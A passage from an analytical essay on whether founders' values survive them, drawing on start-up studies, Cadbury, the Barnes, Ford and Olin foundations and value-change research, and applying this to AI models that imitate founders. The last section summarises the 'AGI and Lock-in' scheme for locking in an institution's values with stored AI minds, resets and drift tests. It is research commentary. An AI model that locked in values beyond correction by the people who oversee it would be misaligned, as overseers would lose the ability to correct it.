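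Start-ups changed less after a founder died, but how much less is uncertain, because two accounts based on interviews with the researchers give different figures. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves* reports that the start-ups were about 50% less likely to change, while Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded* reports a drop of about 24%. The figures may come from different comparisons. Both accounts report that the effect was stronger in recessions.

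The remaining staff may have stayed on the founder's course out of loyalty, or they may have seen the need to change but been unable to, because only the founder had the authority and contacts to move a whole company. Either way, an outsider would see a firm that stays where it is.

Several details favour the second reading. Losing a founder held start-ups back most in recessions, when they most need to adapt. This is not decisive, because loyalty might also harden in a crisis. But the researchers found no sign that people other than founders had a meaningful effect on change, which fits the idea that founders have a special power to redirect a company. Losing a founder also had a weaker effect when the founder had long experience in the company's industry. If loyalty were the explanation, staff would presumably have been at least as reluctant to abandon a trade the founder knew well. It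 seems more likely that some of these founders had themselves been keeping the company in the business they knew.

*Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) adds some indirect support, also using premature deaths, but of non-founders who had joined in a start-up's first year. Losing one of them reduced the company's revenue and employment for at least ten years, while losing someone who had joined later did little lasting damage. Some of a young company's abilities evidently depend on what particular people know. On balance, a lost ability to adapt explains the results better than loyalty does, although nobody has measured loyalty directly.

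If that is right, a company can keep its founder's last policy precisely because it has lost the founder's judgement. J. Willard Marriott started with a root beer stand in Washington and began selling hot food when sales fell in cold weather. He then noticed how many of his customers were travellers, and went into hotels. If he had died in his first summer, his successors could have kept selling only root beer through the winter in the belief that they were following him. Other founders would have wanted their companies to stay the same. Knowledge at Wharton gives the example of Tim Westergren of Pandora, who for years refused to move from curated internet radio to on-demand streaming because he wanted listeners to discover lesser-known musicians. We can't tell whether keeping a founder's policy is faithful to the founder without knowing which kind of founder the company had.

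In a later study, *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (March 2026), Kim and Kim again relied mainly on founders' premature deaths and found that staff turnover rises when a founder leaves. The effect was stronger among employees who had worked alongside the founder for longer. It was also stronger in older and larger start-ups, although one might expect mature companies to depend less on their founders.

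*Set in Stone* describes how a company's culture is preserved in part because people who fit it badly leave. After a founder departs, a company also tends to lose the colleagues who knew the founder best, which works against that effect. Those colleagues are the people best placed to judge whether a model represents the founder accurately, so it would be wise for its builders to consult them early.

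### What new chief executives change

Some evidence suggests that successors shift a company's culture. In *Steering the intangible wheel*, Li, Chen and Shen (2024) measured culture from employees' reviews of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American companies. They found that chief executives had a modest effect on how culture changed, larger than the effect of the industry but smaller than that of the company itself.

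This result can be reconciled with *Set in Stone*, because that study mainly explains the level of a company's culture and this one explains changes in it. If one company's score rises from 20 to 22 under a new chief executive and another's rises from 10 to 12, the difference between the companies accounts for most of the variation in the four scores, but the new executives could still be responsible for all of the change.

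*Set in Stone* also found that scores rose after a change of chief executive but returned to their old level within a few years. When a company dismissed its chief executive for poor performance, the culture shifted for two years and reverted in the third. When the outgoing chief executive was the founder, there was no significant change, perhaps because founders help to choose successors who think as they do.

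Large and lasting changes do happen. Li, Liu and colleagues ranked companies in twenty bands and looked for those that moved at least five bands and stayed there for at least three years. Among S&P 1500 companies, they found 59 such moves upwards and 57 downwards in two decades. These moves tended to accompany wider changes in the company or its surroundings.

That fits a theory of national traditions by Giuliano and Nunn (2021), which Li, Liu and colleagues apply to companies. Inherited customs probably still work if conditions are much as they were for the previous generation, so people have good reason to keep them. When conditions keep changing, the customs are less useful and people drop them sooner. Giuliano and Nunn tested this with temperature and drought records from 500 to 1900, and found that traditions persisted more where the climate had been stable. A founder's customs may therefore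 be weakest when circumstances change, which is also when an imitator's training helps it least. A model that has only cloned the founder's decisions also can't notice, as people can, that a custom has stopped working.

Replacing a founder can be good for business too. Ewens and Marx, in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, found that it improved performance at start-ups backed by venture capital. A simple comparison makes replacement look harmful, because companies that replace a founder are often doing badly already. Ewens and Marx therefore used changes in 14 states' laws on whether executives may join a competitor, which made outside managers easier or harder to hire. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* (2021) found more mixed results among 4,172 Danish start-ups. Those that replaced the founder failed much more often, but the survivors grew considerably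 faster. Neither study measured values, and a successor might well raise profits by giving up something the founder had accepted lower profits to keep.

### How Cadbury kept some of its Quaker values

Cadbury, the British chocolate maker, is a promising case because its founding values are well documented. The company dates from 1824, and its founding family were Quakers, members of a Christian movement that stresses honesty, equality and peace. For *When the Family Leaves the Business, Can Their Values Remain?*, Suddaby, Ng and colleagues (2024) searched the company's archives, read the writings of chairmen from four generations of the family and interviewed past and present managers. They concluded that the values still guided decisions after the family had left, and even after the American food company Kraft bought Cadbury in 2010.

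The researchers argue that the values lasted because the company gradually turned religious commitments into secular ones that any employee could share. It combined Quaker principles with the needs of a business, judged decisions by whether they were morally right, and put the interests of the whole company and the wider community above those of any elite. The values became so firmly embedded that the researchers call them sacred, meaning that nobody could trade them away for profit. The company also acted on them in ways that required sacrifice or set it apart, such as appointing its first female director in 1913.

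This evidence calls for caution, because the researchers describe Cadbury as an extreme case and one of them is a member of the family. The family connection gave them unusual access but makes an independent check more desirable. There is also contrary evidence. During the takeover, Kraft said it expected to keep open a factory at Somerdale, near Bristol, that Cadbury had decided in 2007 to close. Days after winning control, it announced that the closure would go ahead, and the UK's Takeover Panel later publicly criticised Kraft. Even before the sale, the founders' values had not prevented Cadbury from deciding to close the factory.

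Researchers also notice Cadbury because it survived. If companies that abandon their founder's ways fail more often, those ways will look more durable among the survivors than they are. Suppose half of 100 start-ups keep their founder's employment model. If 10% of those fail and 30% of the others do, 45 survivors will have kept the model and 35 will have changed it. Someone who studied only the survivors would conclude that 56% of founders' models last, when the true figure is 50%.

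Li, Liu and colleagues checked for this by repeating their analysis on companies that had left the stock market for reasons other than a merger or takeover. Company constants still accounted for most of the explained variation, but their share fell from 86% to 68%, while the chief executives' share rose from 13% to 29%. The researchers said this was because few of these executives had run another company, which made it hard to separate their effects from the company's. It could also mean that culture is less stable in companies that don't last.

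According to Suddaby and colleagues, the values that survived at Cadbury were goodness, equality, meritocracy and communal cooperation. The list leaves out early Quakers' avoidance of alcohol and ostentation and their refusal to fight in wars. The researchers say that a company's sacred values have to agree with those of the surrounding society. But if only widely shared values last, it is hard to know how much the founders influenced them, since a company with no Quakers in its history might also have come to favour equality. The survival of a value that had gone out of fashion would be stronger evidence of the founders' influence.

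The Cadburys did much of this translation themselves, over several generations, and could judge whether the secular version still reflected what they cared about. A founder without such a family has to rely on other people to make that judgement, as the founder of a charitable trust relies on trustees to apply its purpose.

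## What happens to a founder's purpose when trustees must interpret it?

The trustees of a charitable trust do much the same job as a model of a dead founder would. They have a written purpose, perhaps some detailed rules, and a record of what the founder did, and they have to apply these to conditions the founder never saw. After a few decades, there may be no trustees left who met the founder. A company's culture can change without anyone's permission, but trustees have a legal duty to follow the founder's terms and usually need a court's approval to depart from them. Some trustees have therefore had to argue in public about what the founder mainly wanted.

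Lawyers call the person who creates a trust the settlor, and they call that person's wishes donor intent. Three American founders tried to pass on their intent in different ways. Albert Barnes left detailed instructions, Edsel Ford left a very broad purpose, and John Olin told his trustees to spend all the money and close the foundation.

### What courts can change

American courts have two main ways to alter a charitable trust. The first, called deviation, lets trustees break an instruction to save the purpose behind it. In *Just What the Doctor Ordered?*, Goldman describes the traditional test, which Pennsylvania had adopted. Unless an instruction is impossible or illegal to follow, the trustees must show that circumstances have arisen that the founder did not anticipate, and that obeying the instruction would defeat or substantially impair the trust's purpose. Under a looser test that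 the American Law Institute published in 2003, a change to an administrative instruction only has to further the purpose.

The second is cy-près, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible", which lets a court redirect a gift whose purpose can no longer be carried out. Maine Legislature's *§413. Cy pres* allows this when a purpose has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful, provided the new use is consistent with the settlor's charitable purposes. West Virginia Legislature's *§44D-4-413. Cy pres* directs courts to fulfil the settlor's intention "as nearly as possible", which in principle gives judges less choice.

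Traditionally, a court also had to find that the donor had a general charitable intent, meaning the donor would rather have changed the gift than let it fail. If the donor had cared only about one specific project, the money went back to the donor or, more often, the donor's estate. *Beyond Donor Intent* notes that trust documents rarely settle which kind of intent the donor had, so the question can end up in court. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted in some form, presumes the intent was general.

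Suppose the machine-tool founder had also left money to support the town's machinists through recessions, and automation has since ended their trade. If the founder wanted to protect workers' livelihoods, the nearest use might be to help anyone in the town who loses a job. If the founder wanted local factories to have skilled staff when orders returned, the nearest use might be to train robot technicians. A court has to decide what the gift was for before it can tell which new use is closer to that purpose.

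Deviation requires a similar decision, because the court has to separate the purpose from the means. According to Goldman, the traditional rule lets trustees move an institution that can no longer operate on its original land, even if the founder forbade the move, unless staying there was an essential part of the purpose.

### Barnes and the paintings that had to stay put

Barnes made a fortune from an antiseptic and spent much of it on modern art. In 1922, he created the Barnes Foundation in Lower Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia, to promote education and the appreciation of the fine arts. He ran it as a school and admitted few people besides its students. Its bylaws, quoted in Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Importance of Place* (2006), promised that after he and his wife died, "plain people" who worked in shops and factories would have free access on public days.

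Albert Barnes left unusually strict instructions. After his death, no picture could "ever be loaned, sold or otherwise disposed of" unless it had decayed beyond use, according to the trust document quoted in ArtsJournal's *Albert Barnes' Shaken Foundation* (2023). The paintings were to stay "in exactly the places they are", and nobody could add to the collection or put up new buildings on the site. He also barred the staff and trustees of several local universities from the board, Philanthropy Daily reports.

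Barnes died in 1951, and over the next half-century the foundation ran out of money. Goldman blames the cost of constant litigation and Barnes's own restrictions on how trustees could invest. Some of his instructions therefore helped cause the shortage that made others hard to carry out. In 2002, the trustees asked a court to let the gallery move to central Philadelphia. Three other foundations had offered to help raise $150 million if the gallery moved and the board grew from five members to fifteen.

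Judge Stanley Ott approved the larger board in January 2004, but he wanted proof that moving the gallery was the least drastic way to save the foundation. He asked whether it could raise $50 million by selling a country estate and art that did not hang in the gallery. After six days of hearings, he decided that sales alone probably wouldn't be enough and allowed the move, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004). WHYY's *Barnes move leaves tangled legal legacy, lingering hard feelings* reports that he relied on the doctrine of deviation rather than cy-près because he thought the move changed how the foundation carried out its mission but not the mission itself. The new gallery opened in 2012 with copies of the original rooms.

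The result clearly departed from Barnes's instruction to maintain a gallery in Lower Merion, but it may not have broken his rule about the places of the paintings. Barnes taught by hanging works from different periods beside one another and beside objects such as tools, so that students could see what they had in common. Reading the rule in light of this purpose, the trustees argued that "places" could mean the paintings' positions relative to one another, and the judge accepted their argument.

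Whether the move departed from Barnes's purpose depends on how broadly one states it. If he wanted to teach people about art, a solvent gallery with more visitors does that better than a bankrupt one. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Donors Held Hostage*, written before the dispute ended, argued that he had created the foundation mainly for the way people experienced the paintings there, and that a move would harm this. His own statement of purpose supports the broad reading, and the narrow one draws on how carefully he fixed the details. His documents don't settle whether he would have given up the broad purpose or the details first.

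Pennsylvania's courts have said that a judge in such a case should work out what the settlor "would have done" in the unexpected conditions. Goldman, who openly wanted the gallery to move, concedes that nobody can know. Barnes might have sold a few Renoirs instead. The offer of rescue came from the Philadelphia establishment, which he had fought for much of his life, so it is quite possible he would have refused it out of spite and let his school suffer. As with the newspaper owner who loved print, the best prediction of what Barnes would have done may differ from what served his stated goal. The judge was supposed to consider what Barnes would have done, but the legal test he applied was about what served that goal.

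The one clue Barnes left was a clause for what should happen if the trust became impossible to run. Its property was then to go to a similar purpose, in connection with an existing institution "in Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, or its suburbs". Goldman takes this as a sign that Barnes could accept a location in the city. But the clause was for a trust that had failed completely, not one that was short of money.

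In 2023 the trustees returned to court and won permission to lend a limited number of paintings despite the ban. Barnes Foundation (2023) justified this by the educational mission and by Barnes's own selective lending. ARCS's *The Barnes Foundation can lend its artwork, court rules* reports that the foundation's lawyer made the same point in court, and that a staff member testified that Barnes and his teachers regularly rearranged works for lessons. Goldman, however, writes that Barnes lent paintings almost never, and only grudgingly.

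Even if Barnes had lent freely during his life, that would be weak evidence against the ban, because he wrote the ban to take effect only after his death. He may have trusted only himself to judge which loans were wise. A model trained on a founder's decisions raises the same problem. It can learn that the founder sometimes made exceptions to a rule, but the founder may never have wanted anyone else to make them.

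The hearings on the move were also one-sided. Trustees who ask for a change legally speak for the founder, and few other people have the right to oppose them. Pennsylvania's attorney general could have opposed the move but supported the trustees, and Judge Ott complained that this left him to raise the objections himself. A group of students could take part only in a limited role. A board would be in a similar position if the managers who wanted a factory closed had also built the model of the founder and written the question for it. The board could ask someone to search the archive for evidence against the model's answer.

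### Ford's broad purpose

Edsel Ford, the son of the carmaker Henry Ford, set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000. Ford and Walker recall in *The real story of how the Ford family and Ford Foundation ended…* that it was created for "scientific, educational, and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare". The motive may have been partly financial, since Cutlip cites a historian's suggestion that a 1935 tax law influenced the decision. After Edsel died in 1943 and Henry in 1947, their bequests made the Ford Foundation the largest foundation in the world.

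The Ford Foundation's founders had not explained what they wanted it to do, so others had to decide. Edsel Ford's son, Henry Ford II, became its president in 1943. He appointed the committee that wrote a fuller statement of its mission and helped recruit trustees from outside the family. By 1973 he regretted this. "We lost control the minute we started to enlarge the Board," he said in an interview quoted in *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation* (Fleishman, 2018).

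Henry Ford II resigned from the Ford Foundation's board in December 1976. In his letter to the other trustees, he called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and suggested that many people in philanthropy had forgotten this. Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords* reprints part of the letter, in which he said he did not think they were all socialists. He wrote that the economic system behind the foundation was probably worth preserving, and he asked the trustees to consider how to "strengthen and improve its progenitor".

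Many conservatives came to see Henry Ford II's resignation as proof that a foundation had betrayed its donors. Fleishman, who defends foundations meant to last forever, replies that nobody can depart from an intent that was never clearly expressed. He also points out that Ford stayed on the board for more than thirty years, and in his resignation letter Ford praised the foundation's "magnificent record of achievement".

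Fleishman is right about the written terms. Almost any charitable grant could count as serving the public welfare, so the foundation stayed within its stated purpose. But Edsel and Henry Ford presumably had views about what was good for the public that they left out of the charter. The foundation may have departed from those views without anyone being able to show it. The 1976 letter doesn't settle this, because its author, the founders' heir, was writing about his own concerns.

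Readers then had to interpret the letter too. In a 2015 essay, Darren Walker, then the foundation's president, quoted the "creature of capitalism" line to support its new focus on inequality. He argued that the foundation could meet its obligation to capitalism by dealing with the causes of inequality and spreading the market's benefits more widely. Many of the letter's conservative admirers had taken it as a call to defend free enterprise against its critics. Both sides could quote Henry Ford II accurately because he had asked the trustees to improve capitalism without specifying what was wrong with it.

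A model trained to imitate a founder could likewise find the right sentence in an archive and still have to rely on its earlier training for a view of what capitalism needs.

### Olin's closing date

John Olin, who made his money in chemicals and munitions, was on Cornell University's board in 1969 when armed students took over a building there. He later gave his foundation the task of strengthening free enterprise. The Ford resignation led him to think that if the Ford Foundation could stray from its founders' principles with a Ford on the board, people who didn't share his own principles would probably take over his foundation after he died.

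Olin therefore told his trustees to spend everything within their working lifetimes. James Piereson, the foundation's executive director, described the plan in Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Insider's Guide to Spend Down*. All but one of the trustees Olin chose were business associates who understood his aims, and most were about a generation younger. He expected the foundation to last perhaps 25 years after his death. It received about $50 million when he died in 1982 and another $100 million when his wife died in 1993. By 2001 it was giving away about $20 million a year, roughly a fifth of its assets and four times the legal minimum. It made its last grants in 2005.

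As far as the record shows, the trustees followed both Olin's instructions and his purpose, although the fullest account comes from the man who ran the foundation. Olin chose the plan partly to prevent drift, but also because he thought the problems he cared about were urgent and saw little sense in saving money for later ones. Fleishman thinks a myth about Ford misled Olin and many later donors.

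Olin's method reduces how much interpreting trustees have to do, because the money runs out while people who knew the founder are still in charge and conditions have had less time to change. The drawback is that the foundation can do nothing afterwards. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Right Is Disarming in Philanthropy's War of Ideas* criticizes conservative donors who close their foundations for leaving the field to rivals such as Carnegie and Rockefeller, which plan to operate forever. A company is unlikely to close to protect its founder's values, but it could retire the model that imitates the founder, perhaps when the last colleagues who could correct it have left.

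### Narrow instructions or broad purposes?

Barnes's trustees had to go to court each time they wanted to break one of his rules, and anyone could see them doing it. Ford's trustees could change direction completely without asking a judge. Narrow instructions make departures easy to detect, but they stop fitting sooner the more exactly they describe the founder's own time. A broad purpose such as "public welfare" seldom becomes impossible to carry out, but whoever interprets it must decide what it means.

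Narrow instructions also offer less protection than they seem to. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A lawyerly assessment of breaking Barnes' trust* (2010) reports that judges regularly set restrictions aside and substitute terms that would probably have appalled the donor. One estates lawyer it quotes thought Barnes's restrictions were unworkable and was not surprised by the ruling. Once a court steps in, the founder's wishes again depend on how someone interprets the purpose. Tait (2018) quotes another scholar's complaint that cy-près is so flexible that it too often fails to serve either donors or the public predictably.

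*Donors Held Hostage* advises donors to be specific, but to tie their wishes to a time or place only if they have to. Barnes could have explained that the arrangement of the pictures mattered because he taught from it, and left the location open. In some experiments on teaching values to language models, such explanations also seemed to help the models apply rules. But Barnes may have cared about the location itself. His gallery stood beside an arboretum that he wanted to maintain with it, and he disliked the city's cultural leaders. The advice only helps founders who know which details they can leave out.

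In his documents, Barnes told the trustees to keep the pictures, their arrangement, the site and the school, but he didn't say which to give up first if they couldn't afford them all. One sentence, such as "sell the lesser paintings before you move the gallery", would have answered much of the question that took the court two years. Edsel Ford's charter had the same gap on a larger scale, since it named science, education and charity without ranking them. People building a model of a living founder could ask the founder for such rankings.

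### How common is drift?

William Simon, whom Olin chose as president of his foundation, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Giving Away a Personal Treasury* that by the second generation, and probably sooner, the people running a foundation have forgotten what its donor wanted. Three cases can't show whether he was right, especially since people know about Ford and Barnes because of the disputes, while trustees who follow workable instructions for a century attract little attention.

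Christopher Ryan's *Confusing Cy Près* (2023) is the largest study of court cases, covering more than 1,300 from 1820 to 2019. According to Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, Ryan found that courts routinely use deviation, which is meant for changes to the means, when they should use cy-près, which is meant for changes to the purpose. But we can't tell from court records how often purposes drift overall. Trustees with a purpose as broad as Ford's can reinterpret it without going to court, so the cases mostly involve founders who left terms specific enough to break.

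In *The Quick Spending and the Dead*, Galle (2021) looked for drift outside the courts by combining data on foundations' donors with a large archive of tax returns. According to a summary by Capital Research Center, a conservative group that monitors charities, the ratio of administrative costs to grants rose by about 12% as soon as a foundation's last living donor died, and the share of assets spent each year fell by about 7%. If that 7% is a proportional fall, a foundation that had been spending 6% of its assets a year would now spend about 5.6%. Galle argues that the deaths caused these changes, and the timing supports him. The changes suggest that managers behave somewhat differently once no donor is watching. They don't show that the money went to causes the donors would have disliked, and some donors may have wanted their foundations to spend slowly.

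The causes a foundation supports can also change. The Conversation's *Family foundations change their priorities over time* describes research that followed family foundations' grants over several decades. Many kept supporting the founder's home area long after the founder had died, but eventually gave less there, probably because the children and grandchildren who ran them lived elsewhere. Religious causes also became less of a priority. One foundation reported grants to Catholic churches and schools in 1964 but no longer listed them as an emphasis by the 1990s.

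Over time, the grants seem to reflect the trustees' own lives more and the founder's less, even within a family. But researchers would need the founders' reasons to tell which changes were drift, because the grant records show only what each generation paid for. A founder who gave to the local Catholic school might have cared about the Church, or might have wanted poor children to get a good education and seen that school as the best way to provide it. If it was the second, and the town had since opened better schools, moving the money could have been what the founder wanted.

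## Should the model keep to the leader's past views or follow what the leader would have come to think?

A founder who gave money to a Catholic school in 1964 might have lost interest in it by 1980. Trustees and models can only work from what the founder left behind, and both tend to treat the founder's values as settled when that record ends. A living founder would have kept having experiences that could change those values.

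Suppose a builder makes a perfect copy of the loyal machine-tool founder, who puts the workers' jobs first. Two years later, waste from the plating shop makes children in the town ill. The founder spends weeks with their families and comes to care more about the town's water than about the forty jobs in the plating shop. The copy would still put the jobs first. Telling it about the illnesses might not change its priorities, because the founder's changed through meeting the families, and a written summary might not have the same effect. If the founder had died just after the builder made the copy, nobody would have known that the founder would have come to disagree with it.

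A long archive contains the leader's opinions at both 30 and 70, and a model trained on all of it may blend them into a view the leader never held.

### How much do adults' values change?

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for twelve years. They ranked nine values, such as security, power and benevolence, for each person and compared the order at the start with the order at the end. The correlation averaged 0.61, where 1 means the order stayed the same. It would be 0.65 for someone whose most important value dropped to seventh place while the others kept their order. The average was 0.64 among baby boomers and 0.48 among millennials, the youngest group.

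Some of this apparent change is noise in people's answers. The correlation between people's earlier and later ratings of a single value averaged 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve. If hardly anyone's values changed in the first year, noise explains most of the gap between 0.53 and a perfect correlation of 1. The correlation for the underlying values over twelve years would then be about 0.44 / 0.53, or 0.83.

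*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German studies that followed people into their forties, one for 18 years and the other for 26. Participants came to care more about order, family, tradition and other people's welfare, and less about success and status. Between 40% and 55% of the variation in answers came from changes in each person's answers over time, though this includes noise. Steady trends explained only about 3–10% of the variation, even when the researchers fitted a separate trend for each person.

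Research such as *Set in Stone* can draw on thousands of companies, but long studies of adults' values are rare. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only these Dutch and German studies as taking a true lifespan approach. Neither studied founders, who are often older when they die than the German participants were. In the Dutch study, the average importance of each value hardly changed in the oldest generation, though individuals' rankings still changed.

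### Can founders foresee their own changes?

Some evidence suggests that people underestimate how much their values will change, so a founder who tries to settle the matter by telling the builders that the founder's present values are final may be mistaken. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked 2,717 adults to rate the importance of ten values. Some participants also rated the values as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. At every age, people expected less change over the next decade than people ten years older remembered from the same decade of life. The gap was smaller among older participants but remained in those over 50.

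Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that Quoidbach and colleagues had not followed anyone over time, so the older participants may have exaggerated how much they had changed. The researchers had already checked for this in personality by comparing their results with a separate study that measured the same people twice, about ten years apart. The similarity between that study's two sets of scores was 0.52, close to the 0.51 that people in their own study remembered and below the 0.65 that others predicted. But the separate study used a different questionnaire, and the researchers made no such check for values.

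The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a subtler problem, which is that people who expect to change may still predict their current score. In an example from the blog post *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013), someone scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion and expects to move by 15 points in ten years, but doesn't know in which direction. Their best prediction is 50, the average of 35 and 65, which looks like a prediction of no change. According to the post, the illusion largely disappeared when other people reanalysed the data with this in mind, though only some of the data allowed it. Quoidbach and colleagues had also asked people how much they would change as a person, which mostly avoids the problem, and still found a gap, but that question wasn't about values either.

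*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) did follow the same people over time, 155 students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. Their values changed more than they had predicted, and they were especially bad at predicting that a value would become less important to them. But the study's measure of change includes random variation in answers, and Ellenberg's objection applies to it too. The participants were also about 22, when values are less settled than later in life.

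Whether people underestimate how much their life satisfaction will change depends on whether one looks at the average or counts individuals. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, found that only 36% of 2,390 Americans had expected too little change over about nine years. Quoidbach and colleagues replied that people still underestimated the amount of change on average. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, confirmed that the average change was 0.97 points against a predicted 0.82, but added that most individuals had been accurate or had expected too much change.

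The illusion may therefore be weaker than it first seemed, at least for values. But even without the illusion, a copy can become outdated if the founder's values would have changed in ways that no one, including the founder, could predict.

### Keeping the recorded views or predicting new ones

If the model cites a letter from 1985, anyone with access to the archive can read it, but nobody can look up what the founder would have come to believe by 2026. Keeping to the founder's recorded views therefore makes it harder for managers to pass off their own opinions as the founder's.

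Founders may also want protection from their future selves. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke and makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. He tells her to regard the man who has lost these ideals as someone else. A founder who refuses to lay people off might likewise see a later change of heart as corruption.

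We don't usually hold living people to their past views. If the founder told the board that the 1985 letter was wrong, few directors would still follow it. If the founder would have changed their mind for good reasons, a model that follows the letter preserves a view the founder would have given up. This is the best argument for updating the model to match the views the founder would probably have come to hold.

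Such changes are hard to predict. In the German studies, even a person's own steady trend explained little of the variation, so extending a founder's past trend would probably not help much. As in the extraversion example, when the direction of a change is unknown, the best prediction for someone in the middle of the scale is no change.

For an unusual founder, the best prediction moves towards the average. Let $d$ be the distance between the founder's view and the average executive's, and $r$ the correlation between people's views now and later. If the spread of views stays the same, the best simple prediction of the later distance is

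$$\hat d = r \times d.$$

If a founder's willingness to borrow is 30 points below average, and that view is as stable as the Dutch participants' values seem to be, the correlation $r$ between the founder's earlier and later views is about 0.83 over twelve years, and the predicted distance from the average falls to 25 points. If the correlation keeps falling at the same rate, the distance is 17 points after 36 years. The model's predictions would gradually move toward the views of an average executive, while a real founder would probably have stayed unusual in ways that nobody could foresee.

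A language model could make a more detailed forecast, such as that the founder would have come to accept remote work. But the founder's record ends before any such change, so the forecast would rest largely on what the model has read about other people. Its predictions would then tend to follow the current opinions of people similar to the founder.

Even an accurate forecast of the founder's later views might include changes that nobody should want to copy. The founder might have grown bitter after a lawsuit or stopped listening to bad news, and a board that wants the founder's wisdom presumably doesn't want the model to do the same.

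### Asking a better-informed founder

Ideal-adviser theories in ethics offer a way to include what a person would have learned but leave out the bitterness. They hold that what is good for someone is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of that person would want for them. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A better-informed Lonnie, acting as his adviser, would want him to drink clear fluids. The adviser isn't dehydrated, so Railton asks what he would want if he were about to be in Lonnie's position.

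For a founder, this resembles asking what they would approve after learning the new facts. The newspaper owner who loved print, for example, might have approved a weekly edition. The best argument for this policy is that most people already want something like it. They would rather have an agent act on what they would think if they knew the facts than on a mistake they wrote down.

One difficulty is that the adviser's opinion may depend on the order in which it learns things. Order need not matter when someone only updates beliefs about facts. Under Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds by 3 and then by 5 gives the same result as multiplying by 5 and then by 3. But experiences can also change what people care about, and the order of those changes can matter. Suppose a founder gives jobs a weight of 40 out of 100. Visiting a town whose factory has closed would add 20, and watching a subsidised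 firm collapse would halve the weight. If the visit comes first, the founder ends up at (40 + 20) / 2 = 30. If the collapse comes first, the founder ends up at 40 / 2 + 20 = 40. The experiences are the same in both cases, and the founder has not made a mistake in either.

The philosophers David Sobel (*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, 1994) and Connie Rosati (*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, 1995) doubted that any single adviser could have all the relevant experience. A person may have to live a life to know what it is like, and each life changes how the next one feels. Someone who has lived in twenty cities can't also know what it is like never to have left their village. If there are many possible advisers and they disagree, the theory needs a reason to prefer one of them.

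A more modest version avoids part of this problem by teaching the adviser only the facts that bear on one decision. The builder could present those facts in many orders. If the advice is always the same, the order doesn't matter. If it varies, the founder's values probably don't settle the question, and the board should know that.

### Storing a mind and waking it again

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, propose a similar check as part of a much more ambitious scheme. They ask whether an institution could pursue the same values for millions of years if it had artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that this would be possible, without recommending it. Their method for interpreting the institution's values works roughly as follows:

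1. Store one or more whole minds. These could be digital emulations of human brains, or AI systems that have discussed many difficult cases with the institution's creators.
2. Keep copies in many places and correct any errors in the data.
3. When a new question comes up, start a fresh copy in its original state and tell it only what it needs to know.
4. For an important decision, start many copies, give them the evidence and arguments in different orders, and let them compare their conclusions.

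The storage part is the easiest to defend. Suppose there are three copies and each has an independent 1% chance of corrupting a particular item. A majority vote fails only if at least two copies are wrong, which has a probability of

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003.$$

More copies reduce this quickly. Human traditions lack this protection, which is why the exaggerated estimates in the dark-room experiment faded after a few generations.

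But error correction only preserves what the builder put in. If the builder mistook a thrifty founder for a loyal one, all three copies will contain the same mistake, and comparing them won't reveal it. Finnveden and colleagues point out that we can't work out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about dilemmas created by new technologies, because they didn't write down enough of their views. Finnveden and colleagues hope to solve this problem by storing minds, but a company that trains a model on a founder's papers has stored only the builder's reconstruction of the founder's mind.

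Applying the stored values depends on solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Finnveden and colleagues say that nobody has solved it. They think a simpler version is probably solvable, because the AI would need only human-level ability and a dominant institution could take its time and ban unaligned rivals. A company building a model of its founder has competitors and a limited budget, so it can't count on those advantages.

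They also concede that fresh copies may not stay faithful. People's values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and an AI's may be too. If so, a company couldn't protect the AI's values separately while letting everything else change, and learning about a new situation could shift them. Resetting the model removes any drift from earlier conversations but not the effect of the briefing, and a copy of someone who died in 1989 would need a long briefing before it could say anything useful about data centres.

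The economist Robin Hanson describes a related problem in *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about a future society of emulated minds. He argues that minds, like large computer programs, become less flexible as they adapt to more experience. Resetting a mind restores its flexibility, but its memories of the world become more outdated every year. The board would have to choose between an experienced copy that may have drifted and a fresh one that understands less.

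Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that it can be unclear "what counts as drift and what counts as reacting appropriately to new information". One of their tests gives a less-informed copy a short, accurate summary of the better-informed copy's current aims. If the less-informed copy confidently judges that these aims break a rule it treats as unbreakable, the institution should suspect drift. The test could catch real corruption, but it favours the older view. A copy of the newspaper owner that hadn't read the accounts might call the end of the daily edition a betrayal, even if the owner would have approved it after reading them.

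The institution could also refuse to consider any argument that repeatedly made the copies disagree. Its values would then stay stable, even if they were incoherent. That might suit a founder like Parfit's nobleman, but it defeats the purpose of asking what a better-informed founder would think.

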